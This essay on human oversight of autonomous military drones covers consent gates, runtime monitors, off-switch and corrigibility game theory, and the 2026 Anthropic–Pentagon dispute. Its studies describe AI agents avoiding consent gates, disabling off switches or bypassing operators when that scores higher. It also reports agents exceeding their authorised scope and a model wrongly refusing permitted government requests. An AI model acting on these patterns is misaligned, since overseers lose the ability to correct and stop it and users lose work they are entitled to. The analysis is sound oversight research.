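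These objections don't show that a person should always decide. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) uses a mathematical model to examine when an algorithm's designer should pass a decision to a better-informed human with different preferences. It finds that always keeping a human in the loop makes decisions strictly worse for some of the people affected. In the model, delegation is worthwhile only if the designer would make the same decision as the human given the human's information. This condition is just as sensible when a person delegates to a machine. A colonel should want software to make the choice that the colonel would make with the same information, which is a stricter requirement than that the software share the colonel's general tendencies.

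Whether a decision may be delegated therefore depends largely on how much authority the machine receives and who would decide without it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person must weigh an AI's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Trusting it with every possible problem would require it to have almost perfect values and the person to have complete confidence in its beliefs. Giving it much less authority can be reasonable even when those conditions are not met. If a soldier with a week's medical training faces fifteen casualties and has no radio, software that scored well on similar cases may be the best judge available of whom to treat first. The same score would be a poor reason to use the software in a hospital where an experienced surgeon is free.

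## Designing a goal-directed agent that people can oversee

A commander who delegates an hour-long search to a drone doesn't approve each choice it makes, so the drone's design has to limit those choices. Six parts of the design help people keep control: an objective with an operating envelope, consent gates where the drone must wait for a person's approval, a runtime monitor, a rule for what the drone does if it loses its communications link, the operator's display and the records. Each part helps meet a design requirement that Directive 3000.09 applies once the drone carries a weapon, although the directive doesn't list the parts themselves.

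### The objective and its envelope

An operating envelope sets the time, place, task and conditions in which the drone may act. Designers can build it into the objective or enforce it separately. Suppose the software gains 10 points for each vehicle it reports and loses 100 for leaving the valley. If it predicts more than ten extra vehicles beyond the ridge, leaving gives it a better score. With a separate hard limit, the software rules out every route out of the valley before comparing scores, however many vehicles it might find there.

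Penalties suit matters of degree, such as false reports. If the drone earns 10 points for each correct report and loses 5 for each false one, it gains on average by reporting any shape with more than a one-in-three chance of being a vehicle. An intelligence officer who wants reports only when that chance is above 90% needs to raise the penalty to 90 points.

The envelope helps meet the duty to keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended. It fails when nobody writes down a limit that matters. For instance, a boundary around the valley does not keep the drone away from a weekly market inside it.

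Limits on conditions are harder to set, because someone has to know the conditions in which the software works. In its ANSR programme, DARPA asked performers to identify "assured regions", where analysis shows that the software meets its specification, and "regions of no-assurance". The assured regions had to cover as much of the expected mission as possible. If the analysis covers daylight but not dusk, the operating envelope could end at sunset.

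### Consent before irreversible acts

A consent gate stops the drone from taking a particular action until a person agrees to it. Gates belong mainly on irreversible acts, such as firing a weapon or dropping a sensor that an enemy could find. Putting them on ordinary route changes would overload an operator who supervises many drones. For a semi-autonomous weapon, a gate helps meet the requirement that an operator select the target.

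The gate should be separate from the search software, for example in a circuit that releases the weapon only after receiving a signed message from the console. Consent should also name the target and expire. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck and a bus parks beside it 90 seconds later. If consent expires after 30 seconds, the drone has to send a new request.

Gates fail when designers misjudge what is irreversible. A drone can fly outward in small, reversible steps until its battery can no longer get it home. No single step would trigger a gate, so the design also needs a limit on the combined effect of the steps.

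With a human on the loop, the operator has a veto instead. Suppose the drone sends an alert 8 seconds before an irreversible act.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the console | 1 second | 1 second |
| The operator notices it | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The operator judges the act | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| The veto reaches the drone | 1 second | 9 seconds |

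The operator makes the right decision just as the drone acts, and the veto arrives a second late.

One remedy is to alert the operator earlier. Nine seconds' notice would be just enough if every step always took the same time, but people vary. If the total time is normally distributed with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, half of all vetoes would still be late. The alert would have to come 12.3 seconds ahead for 95% of vetoes to arrive in time, and 13.7 seconds ahead for 99%. The drone would then have to predict further into the future. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels another 85 metres in the extra 5.7 seconds, and may turn off or pass a school bus. Earlier alerts therefore produce more warnings about acts the drone later abandons, which add to the operator's work.

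The other remedy is for the agent to wait for consent by default. It then acts late if the answer is slow, and doesn't act if the message is lost. This is the better rule for most irreversible acts, since a nine-second delay matters little when the target is a parked truck, but it is a poor rule for a gun defending against twenty missiles, because the damage caused by waiting can't be undone either. Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by making the point of no return later. If the drone can break off its dive until two seconds before impact, a veto can still work during most of the dive.

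### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the drone and takes over when it is about to cross a limit. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-risk engineering work, traces to a 2001 publication by Sha. Complicated software controls the drone most of the time, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. In the version that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines, the monitor predicts what the next command would do, passes it on if the result is safe, and otherwise substitutes a command from the backup controller. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the complicated software.

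The drone is safe only if it is inside the boundary and has enough room to turn back. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is about 71 metres. If it flies straight at the valley's edge and takes half a second to react, the monitor must intervene at least 81 metres before the edge.

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used in ACE, has flown with a monitor that makes this kind of calculation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. The position counts as safe if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition the backup controller can maintain, such as level flight. As the aircraft nears a limit, the software gradually blends the backup commands with the pilot's.

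Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the monitor enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights don't show how the monitor would handle an AI pilot's commands, because it supervised only a human pilot. They are still good evidence that a monitor can contain bad commands on a fast, full-sized aircraft.

This component serves the directive's duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It often fails because its model of the machine is wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that one common version simulates a single path and assumes the system is deterministic. A gust of wind can make that path wrong. Damage is a worse problem. If a broken wing surface limits the drone to a 15-degree bank, its turning radius grows to about 152 metres, and a monitor still set for 71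 metres will act too late. Controllers like those in DARPA's LINC programme could recalculate the limit, but the simple verified monitor would then depend on an estimate from learning software.

Even a monitor that works correctly can interfere with the mission. DARPA warned in the ANSR announcement that frequent use of a fallback compromises the machine's ability to do its job. A unit whose drone turns back every few minutes will be tempted to loosen the limits that trigger the fallback.

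The monitor may also check the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles with random faults in their high-level commands and found that keeping a vehicle safe was not enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. Similarly, a search drone could avoid every hillside but survey the wrong half of the valley. To address this, the paper adds a second check that compares each command with the mission.

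Every drone in a swarm may carry the same faulty monitor. *GURU* reports that nuclear engineers' main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second monitor written by another team would cost more but would be less likely to fail in the same conditions as the first.

### When the link fails

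The directive's requirement to limit the consequences of failures also applies to a lost link. The right response depends on what the armed drone is doing when the link fails.

| Activity | Possible response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Continue within the envelope for ten minutes, then return | Nobody can redirect it |
| Waiting for consent | Drop the request and resume searching | It may lose the truck |
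| Attacking a target that the operator selected | Continue only while the consent is valid | Nobody can call it off |
| Attacking a target that it selected under supervision | Break off | An enemy can stop attacks by jamming |

Designers also have to decide when the link counts as failed. Suppose the console sends a signal every second and 2% of the signals get lost at random. If one missing signal counts as a failure, the drone will report a failure about every 50 seconds. If three in a row are required, false alarms come about once in 35 hours, but the drone may fly 60 metres or more before it reacts to a real failure. Hills block several signals at once, so designers would have to use field tests to set the final number.

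A link can also fail in only one direction, so the operator sees a normal picture while the drone receives nothing. The console should mark a veto as delivered only after the drone acknowledges it. Returning home is risky too, because an enemy who jams the link can follow the drone back to the people who launched it.

### Showing intent as well as status

A status display shows the drone's position, battery level and current task. A display of intent also shows the drone's next significant action, the reason for it, and how long the operator has to stop it. For example, it might show that the drone will descend in 12 seconds to inspect a shape with a 62% chance of being a truck. The U.S. Department of Defense requires screens to make clear which actions the system will perform, which is difficult without a display of intent.

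More information doesn't always help the operator. In the LINC announcement, DARPA observed that diagnostic displays are meant to help people repair a system, and that the operator has to interpret them. The display should therefore start with the choice the operator faces and keep the supporting figures one step away.

The display also has to show how uncertain the software is. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that software which classifies objects also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its answer should hold. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown". A screen that labels every shape either "truck" or "not truck" removes the information an operator most needs before overruling the software.

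Intent displays fail when the plan changes after the operator has read it. If a drone replans every second and announces a descent 12 seconds ahead, its plan may change 12 times before the descent begins. For an irreversible act, the software should either keep to the plan on the screen or cancel it and send a new alert.

### Records that allow reconstruction

Keeping records helps meet the duty to make the technology auditable. If the armed drone attacks a tractor after an operator consents, investigators need the camera image, the software's estimate, the alternatives it rejected, the versions of the software and envelope, what the screen showed and when the operator answered. The recognition software needs work if the estimate was 92% and the image shows glare, but the fault is in the display if the estimate was 55% and the screen didn't show it.

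The estimates take up too little storage to justify leaving them out of the record. If the drone divides the valley into 1,000 cells and saves a four-byte estimate for each cell every second, an hour's flight produces 14.4 megabytes. The drone could also transmit the estimates in flight, at 32 kilobits per second, so that some of the record survives a crash.

Even a complete record can be useless if the drone's and console's clocks are out of sync. If the drone's clock runs two seconds ahead, investigators may not be able to tell whether a veto arrived before the attack. A system that turns images directly into commands may have no estimate or list of alternatives to record.

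### Whether the agent gains by deferring

Separate gates and monitors reduce how much people must rely on the agent's software, but that software still affects when a request reaches the operator. If the drone's objective rewards only vehicles found per hour, every request takes time away from the search, and the drone can raise its score by choosing routes that avoid the gates. Designers therefore have to consider whether the objective gives the agent a reason to defer to the operator.

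*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this with a simple model. A robot can act without consulting the person, tell the person its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the act or stop it. The robot's goal is to produce value for the person, but it is unsure of the act's value, U. Stopping is worth 0.

Suppose the unarmed drone is considering a low pass to identify a vehicle. With probability 0.2, the enemy notices the drone and moves, and U is −30. Otherwise, U is +10. The expected value of acting alone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A person who knows which case applies will allow the pass only if U is positive, so the expected value of deferring is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

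In general, deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Without the person, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). The first value is at least as large as the second because the person rejects the action whenever U is negative, while the robot must accept or reject it based on the average.

If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, or 8 − 14e.

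| Who decides | Average value |
|---|---|
| The drone alone | 2 |
| A person who never errs | 8 |
| A person who errs 10% of the time | 6.6 |
| A person who errs 30% of the time | 3.8 |
| A person who errs 43% of the time | About 2 |
| A person who approves everything | 2 |

Deferring stops being better when e reaches 6/14, or about 0.43. The last row matters more for real operators. A person who approves every request adds nothing, so if asking takes any time, the drone does better without asking. Nominal supervision therefore removes most of the value of supervision and the agent's incentive to seek it.

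The agent's confidence matters just as much. If the drone's software estimates a 99% chance of a good outcome, deferring has the higher expected payoff only if the operator errs less than about 3% of the time. Suppose the true chance is still 80% and the operator errs 10% of the time. The overconfident drone acts alone and gets an average payoff of 2, although deferring would have averaged 6.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent also produces less value when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

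### What the game assumes

The model assumes that the robot's goal is the person's benefit, which is false for a drone with a badly chosen objective. It also covers only one decision and assumes that the person is the only source of information about U and that asking has no drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

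The original analysis of human error assumed that the person errs mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's belief about U is bell-shaped. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The largest change is in what the person and the assistant each know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that wants to run code to delete files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the code works with. Each case is equally likely.

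| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average value of 1. The assistant does better if it asks only about new code and runs old code at once, since the worst result of running old code is −1. This raises the average to 1.75, so bypassing the person half the time is better for this assistant even when the person is perfectly rational.

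Garber and colleagues also show that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, which is another reason to show the drone's operator the evidence as well as the request. But partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing a limited message, sometimes make the best policy defer less.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps private information on both sides and adds penalties for asking and overseeing. In its off-switch example, asking only about risky proposals works better than asking every time. An agent that always asks tells the person nothing about which proposals are risky, so the person either lets them all through or stops good ones along with bad.

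Whether an agent should override a mistaken order is a harder question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can produce more value by acting on that person's underlying preferences than by obeying literally. Departing from instructions in this way may be acceptable in a film recommender. But a soldier's order to stop an armed drone has to work even when the software estimates that the order is a mistake, because the estimate itself may be wrong.

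In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks deference to people above the task. A "corrigible" agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every setting of a broad class, including settings where the agent can tamper with its own reward. He instead uses five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

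Each objective has a weight large enough that gains on lower-priority objectives can't outweigh it. This only works because the task reward has a maximum. If a search can earn at most 100 points, an agent that loses 1,000 for bypassing the operator can never come out ahead by doing so. By contrast, the reward for enough trucks could outweigh the earlier penalty for leaving the valley.

In the one-step version, the agent waits for the person whenever it can, which would overwhelm someone supervising a hundred drones. Deference also does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi's proof that people benefit requires a vigilant person who stops harmful acts.

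### Learning from interruptions

An agent that keeps learning while people supervise it may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Suppose a drone finds ten vehicles an hour on the north side of a valley and six on the south, but the operator recalls half of the northern flights just after they start because of other aircraft. The recalled flights find nothing, so the northern average falls to five and the drone learns to search the south.

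Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if the effect of interruptions on what it learns disappears over time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says such an agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. Under this treatment, Q-learning, a standard learning method, qualifies because it values an action by the best action that could follow. Sarsa, a similar method, needs a modification because it uses the action that actually follows, even if that action was forced. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation despite interruptions.

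A safely interruptible agent also learns nothing useful from being stopped, whereas the agent in the off-switch game treats a stop as evidence that its plan was bad. An agent should learn from the stop if the operator recalled the drone because it was frightening farmers, but not if the reason was air traffic. The console could let the operator mark which kind of stop it was.

### Agents built on large language models

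If a large language model planned the search, an officer could type an instruction to look for vehicles near the bridge and keep away from the farm. This is convenient, but "keep away" doesn't specify a distance. Other software would have to turn the instruction into a boundary on a map, and the officer would have to confirm it before the flight. Otherwise the envelope would depend entirely on how the model interpreted the instruction.

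The off-switch calculation also becomes harder to apply, because it needs probabilities and values, and a language model may have no explicit estimate of U. The model can write that it is 80% sure, but designers have to test whether it is right in about 80% of such cases. The reason it gives for an action is also generated text and may not describe what produced the action, so the display and records shouldn't depend on it alone.

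Consent gates also have to cover more actions when the agent is a language model. A conventional drone has a short list of commands, while a language model connected to other software may be able to send messages, change files or command other machines. AI developers' reports from 2026 show that current agents do not always stay within their authorised scope. Gates and limits outside the model are therefore necessary, even if its instructions describe the scope clearly.

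In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) tried to add oversight to a model without changing the model. At each step, one added component chose whether to act or ask, and a second, the supervisor, chose whether to trust or oversee. Oversight took effect only when the first asked and the second chose to oversee. They trained two 30-billion-parameter language models for these roles on simulated office and household tasks. The risks included giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock and making a financial trade without confirming the details.

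The training reduced safety violations, and the models learned to ask and oversee mainly at risky points. Overman and Bayati also prove that, when the two sides' rewards meet certain conditions, an agent can't benefit from acting more independently if doing so harms the person. This is promising for deciding where to use limited attention. But the supervisor in the experiment was a language model, which doesn't get tired or distracted as a soldier does. The supervisor also can't override an agent that doesn't ask. That restriction helps in studying incentives, but an armed drone would need a stop that works whether or not the drone asks.

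### Which verification methods carry over

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a precise specification. According to Zheng and colleagues, applying it directly to large models raises severe problems of scale and specification. For example, nobody has a complete formal definition of what a truck looks like, so engineers can't write the exact specification needed to prove that a model recognises trucks.

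One proposal is to prove properties of the parts around the model, which helps to interpret the scene and suggest plans but does not directly control the machine. A "contract" states what each part assumes and what it should deliver. For the search drone, a contract might specify a position error below 5 metres in 95% of cases if the camera has a clear view. The monitor can add those 5 metres to its margin at the valley's edge, and the drone can turn back if fog makes the assumption false. The proposal is a research agenda, so its value for a complete weapon still needs testing.

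Parts of this design have already flown. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety case for these small monitors combined a proof that their code was correct with randomised tests to show that they wouldn't crash or use too much time and memory.

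These methods carry over well to limits that can be stated exactly. Engineers can check that every accepted route stays inside the valley, or that the weapon never fires without a valid consent message, whichever model proposed the action. But if the model mislabels a tractor as a truck and the operator agrees, the attack passes all of these checks.

Evidence about recognition therefore has to come mostly from tests. If the drone completes 3,000 independent, realistic trials without attacking a tractor, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such attacks is below about one in 1,000. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a new version of the model may need new trials. Repeating them is expensive when developers update the software every few weeks.

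Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a fixed, finite period are possible. A drone whose software stays the same during a one-hour mission is therefore much easier to verify than one that can rewrite itself. Designers can freeze the model before launch and keep the gates, monitor and records where an update to the model can't change them.

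## Who may attach oversight conditions to the work

A search drone will have a consent gate, a monitor and usable records only if someone with power over the project requires them. The European Union sets a legal minimum for the weapons research it funds. DARPA officials can set conditions at their discretion, and software suppliers can write limits into their terms. In 2026, such limits led to litigation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

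| Who sets the condition | What happens if the armed drone breaks it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union, by law | The project gets no EU money | The European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| DARPA, in an announcement or award | DARPA rejects the proposal or withholds money | DARPA's officials |
| A supplier, in its terms | The supplier refuses to sell or ends the contract | The supplier, though a buyer can also go elsewhere |

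### A minimum in European law

The European Defence Fund pays for military research and development, mostly by groups of organisations from at least three countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €9.5 billion, a third of it for research. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and ..." in strikes on people. The fund may support early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, such as a gun that shoots down missiles.

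The ban became narrower during drafting. According to *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), the European Parliament first proposed to exclude weapons without meaningful human control over attacks on "individual targets" of any kind. The final text excludes only weapons without "the possibility for" such control over strikes on people. All 27 member governments voted for the final text, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

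The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "meaningful human control" or "strikes against humans". An armed search drone that attacks trucks on its own will kill drivers, yet its makers could say that it targets vehicles. If the drone has one mode that requires consent and another that doesn't, they could also say that human control is possible. Whether the ban covers early research is also slightly unclear, because the regulation distinguishes "research actions" from "development actions" and the ban refers to "actions for the development" of these weapons. But the ban appears among the rules common to both, so reading it to include research is at least as natural.

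Even so, a legal minimum has a large advantage over the US approach. A team knows about the ban before it designs anything, and no official can waive it because a weapon is urgently needed. The fund can't pay for a drone built to hunt people with no possibility of control, however good its other results are.

The ban applies only to EU money. The fund normally pays at most 20% of the cost of a prototype, or 55% with every available bonus, so a team with a €10 million prototype would lose between €2 million and €5.5 million. A national government could pay the whole cost instead. The EU doesn't own the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves exports to member states. A government could therefore buy a drone with a consent gate and pay someone to remove the gate.

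The fund closes at the end of 2027, and the ban will end then unless the law establishing the fund's successor repeats it. A December 2025 amendment opened the fund to Ukraine, which is at war and has strong reasons to want autonomous weapons, but left the ban unchanged.

### How the ethics screening works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, screens each proposal for ethical problems before signing a funding agreement. Applicants first assess their own project. Commission officials and independent experts then identify proposals that raise serious issues and examine them more closely. They can write conditions into the funding agreement and must reject any proposal they consider ethically unacceptable.

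According to Turek, applicants whose projects use AI must explain which functions of a weapon will be autonomous, whether the AI could make it indiscriminate, and how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of a decision. Before receiving any money, the search drone's designers would have to write down whether the software or the operator chooses the truck. DARPA's standard criteria don't require this.

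There is little public evidence about how well the screening works. ENAAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and notes that the EU excluded no companies from the fund's 2021 call. That figure covers only exclusions under general financial rules, so it doesn't show how many proposals the ethics experts rejected or changed. A ban can also work by discouraging applications, leaving none to reject. ENAAT's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since Turek recommended in 2024 that officials from the fund explain in international discussions how they apply the test of meaningful human control, which suggests that outsiders didn't know how it was applied.

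The ethics screening also gives a team no reason to exceed the minimum, because none of the fund's six general criteria for choosing among eligible proposals concerns human control. Those criteria include innovation, competitiveness and cooperation across borders.

### What a ban would add to a DARPA announcement

DARPA could write a similar ban into its announcements without waiting for Congress. It might refuse to fund developing any weapon that selects and attacks people unless an operator can approve or stop each attack. Reviewers could then cite a published rule to reject a proposal for such a weapon, even if the programme manager forgot to include an oversight metric.

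The effect would depend on the proposal:

- The unarmed search drone would be unaffected, even if its reports later went to a gun battery.
- A gun that attacks only missiles would remain eligible.
- A drone that attacks trucks on its own would remain eligible unless the ban covered attacks likely to kill the people inside.
- A team that wanted to build a people-hunting drone to test defences against it would need an exception like the European one.

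The ban would therefore mainly affect armed prototypes and have little effect on basic research and early software, where designers make many of the choices that are hard to reverse.

It would also create a conflict within the Defense Department, because DARPA would be refusing to study unsupervised weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve and the department may field. The services could pay for that research themselves, perhaps with less attention to oversight than DARPA would give. Screening would also take time. If experts needed four weeks to examine the proposals, the whole review would take twice the 28 days that DARPA allows.

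The best argument for leaving the matter to DARPA's officials is that they can require more than a minimum. A programme manager can require operators to halt any of four drones within two seconds and pay only the teams that achieve it, which the European ban cannot do. These officials also answer to the Secretary of Defense and the president. But they can also choose to require nothing, and DARPA could drop a ban it wrote for itself from the next announcement. A short ban for armed prototypes, combined with metrics chosen for each programme, would probably cost little and cover more cases than either alone.

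### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Defense Department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

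In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

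Hegseth saw the same limits as an attempt "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At a meeting on 24 February he had called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

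Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract wording and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

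His memo gave two reasons that bear directly on oversight. It said Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The memo also said Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Even so, if a supplier asked questions during one operation, a commander might reasonably worry about the next one.

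### Two courts and two laws

The department had used two supply chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

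On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

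Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought a company does not become a supply chain risk merely by enforcing its limits openly and honestly.

The two rulings on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude mostly concern different points in time, though they seem to disagree. Judge Lin found that the company could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivery, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had hidden access. The appeals court was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. These can cause problems without bad intent. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until the company and its partners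 fixed the problem.

The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but testing won't find every refusal. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test with 3,000 independent requests would miss the fault about 74% of the time. However, any supplier's model could have such faults, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings people can't inspect. The remaining question was whether the department could trust Claude's developer.

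Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are weak evidence of how often the court steps in, because they include only cases where it did. The request was still pending in late November.

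Michael had not changed his view by then. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms prevented the department from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much wider than the two in the court record. If the terms went that far, his case would be stronger, because an engineer couldn't use Claude even to check the search drone's navigation code.

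OpenAI says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes the dispute harder to explain by the limits alone. The difference may lie in their exact wording, in who interprets them, or, as Judge Lin's findings suggest, in the public quarrel.

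### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a system off

While the lawsuits continued, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. As well as ordering the update of Directive 3000.09, it requires the AI that national-security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. A drone that obeys an order to search only the north side of a valley is steerable. It is also controllable if its operator can see that it has drifted south and call it back.

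Neither definition specifies who must have the ability or how quickly it must work. A headquarters that reviewed the drone's records each evening and corrected its software overnight could claim to control it, even though nobody could have stopped an attack that afternoon. Steerability also doesn't help if the objective is badly chosen, as with a drone rewarded only for the number of vehicles it reports.

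The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible precaution, since a manufacturer might otherwise be able to ground a drone remotely over an unpaid invoice. The rule is aimed at companies and adversaries, so designers can still give the operator a stop function. But it also affects useful interventions by suppliers. A company that found its recognition software was mistaking school buses for trucks would need the government's approval before changing the software on drones in use.

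It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals and usage limits. A contract that bans autonomous attacks doesn't give the supplier a technical means of preventing them, whereas a model trained to refuse to plan such attacks could prevent them even though the supplier would have no way to intervene directly.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. The rule extends to subcontractors. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern, and its policy covers subjects ranging from rapid adoption to civil liberties. In principle, agencies could therefore have to end contracts with a company that kept delivering uncontrollable drones or with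 one that kept insisting on limits.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised the right things about testing and control. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only lip service to civil liberties.

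### How far these terms reach into research

The new terms, as worded, apply unevenly to research. Hegseth's January order covers contracts "through which AI services are procured". That plainly includes a chatbot subscription, but it may not include a DARPA contract to invent a search algorithm, because that contract buys research. NSPM-11's rule on disabling systems covers systems that people depend on for their missions, which would exclude most laboratory prototypes.

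The rule on ending contracts has no exception for research. It applies to companies rather than projects, so a firm could lose a DARPA contract because of terms it attached to a different product. The rule may not cover grants and other transactions, because the memorandum refers only to contracts.

The order to remove Claude is the clearest example of a condition that is written into awards. In March the department's chief information officer told its organisations to add the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defence companies. A company building the search drone under a DARPA contract would therefore have to stop using Claude for that work, even for writing test software.

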